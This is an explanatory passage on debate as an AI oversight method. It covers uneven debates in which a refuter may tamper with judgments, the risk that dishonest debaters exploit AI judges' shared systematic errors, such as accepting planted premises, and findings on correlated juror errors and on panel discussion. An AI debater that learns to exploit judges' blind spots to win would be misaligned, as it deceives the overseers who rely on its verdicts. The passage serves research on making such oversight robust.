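The proposed remedy is an uneven debate in which Alice tries to prove a claim and Bob tries to refute it. Bob is allowed to tamper with some of the judgments that the debate relies on. This is meant to ensure that Alice wins only with an argument that doesn't depend on the judge being right about any small set of questions. An argument that depends on the judge accepting the word "failing" would lose, but so would a sound argument that depends on one fact, such as whether the software works.

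The assumption covers errors whose location is unknown. If organisers already know that judges tend to accept claims introduced by phrases such as "its failing software", they can address that weakness separately, for example by having another model list each speech's presuppositions before the judge reads it.

Using several judges is another possible remedy. According to Carro and colleagues, *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, a 2026 paper by Konstantinos Voudouris, Kristin Witte and Elif Akata, argues that judges' systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win and that diverse juries might reduce the danger. Alice would then need an argument that fools most of the jurors. As with human panels, this works only if the jurors make different mistakes. Voudouris and colleagues also want researchers to test judges on the most misleading claims that a debater could reach, because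 a judge can do well on average and still make errors that debaters will learn to exploit in training.

AI judges seem to share a great many weaknesses. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports how strongly the errors of AI jurors go together, on a scale where 0 means that they are independent and 1 means that they are identical. For juries made up of copies of one model, the correlation on one benchmark was between 0.66 and 0.97. A standard formula converts a correlation ρ among *n* jurors into an equivalent number of independent ones:

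*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)

With a correlation of 0.7, seven jurors are worth about 1.3 independent ones, and with 0.95, barely more than one. Juries that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Carro and colleagues found some benefit from diversity when AI judges discussed a debate before deciding. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after discussion, which could be due to chance. In panels that mixed five models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the panels of copies, judges in the minority gave in to the majority more often when they were right than when they were wrong, while the reverse was true in the mixed panels of seven. The mixed panels also gave each judge a different fictional background, so the choice of models may not explain all of the difference.

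These figures come from ordinary errors, not from framings designed to mislead. Before relying on a jury, organisers could show each candidate judge the same debates with and without a planted premise and record which judges' verdicts change. If the same premises mislead two judges, using both is little better than using one, even if different companies built them.
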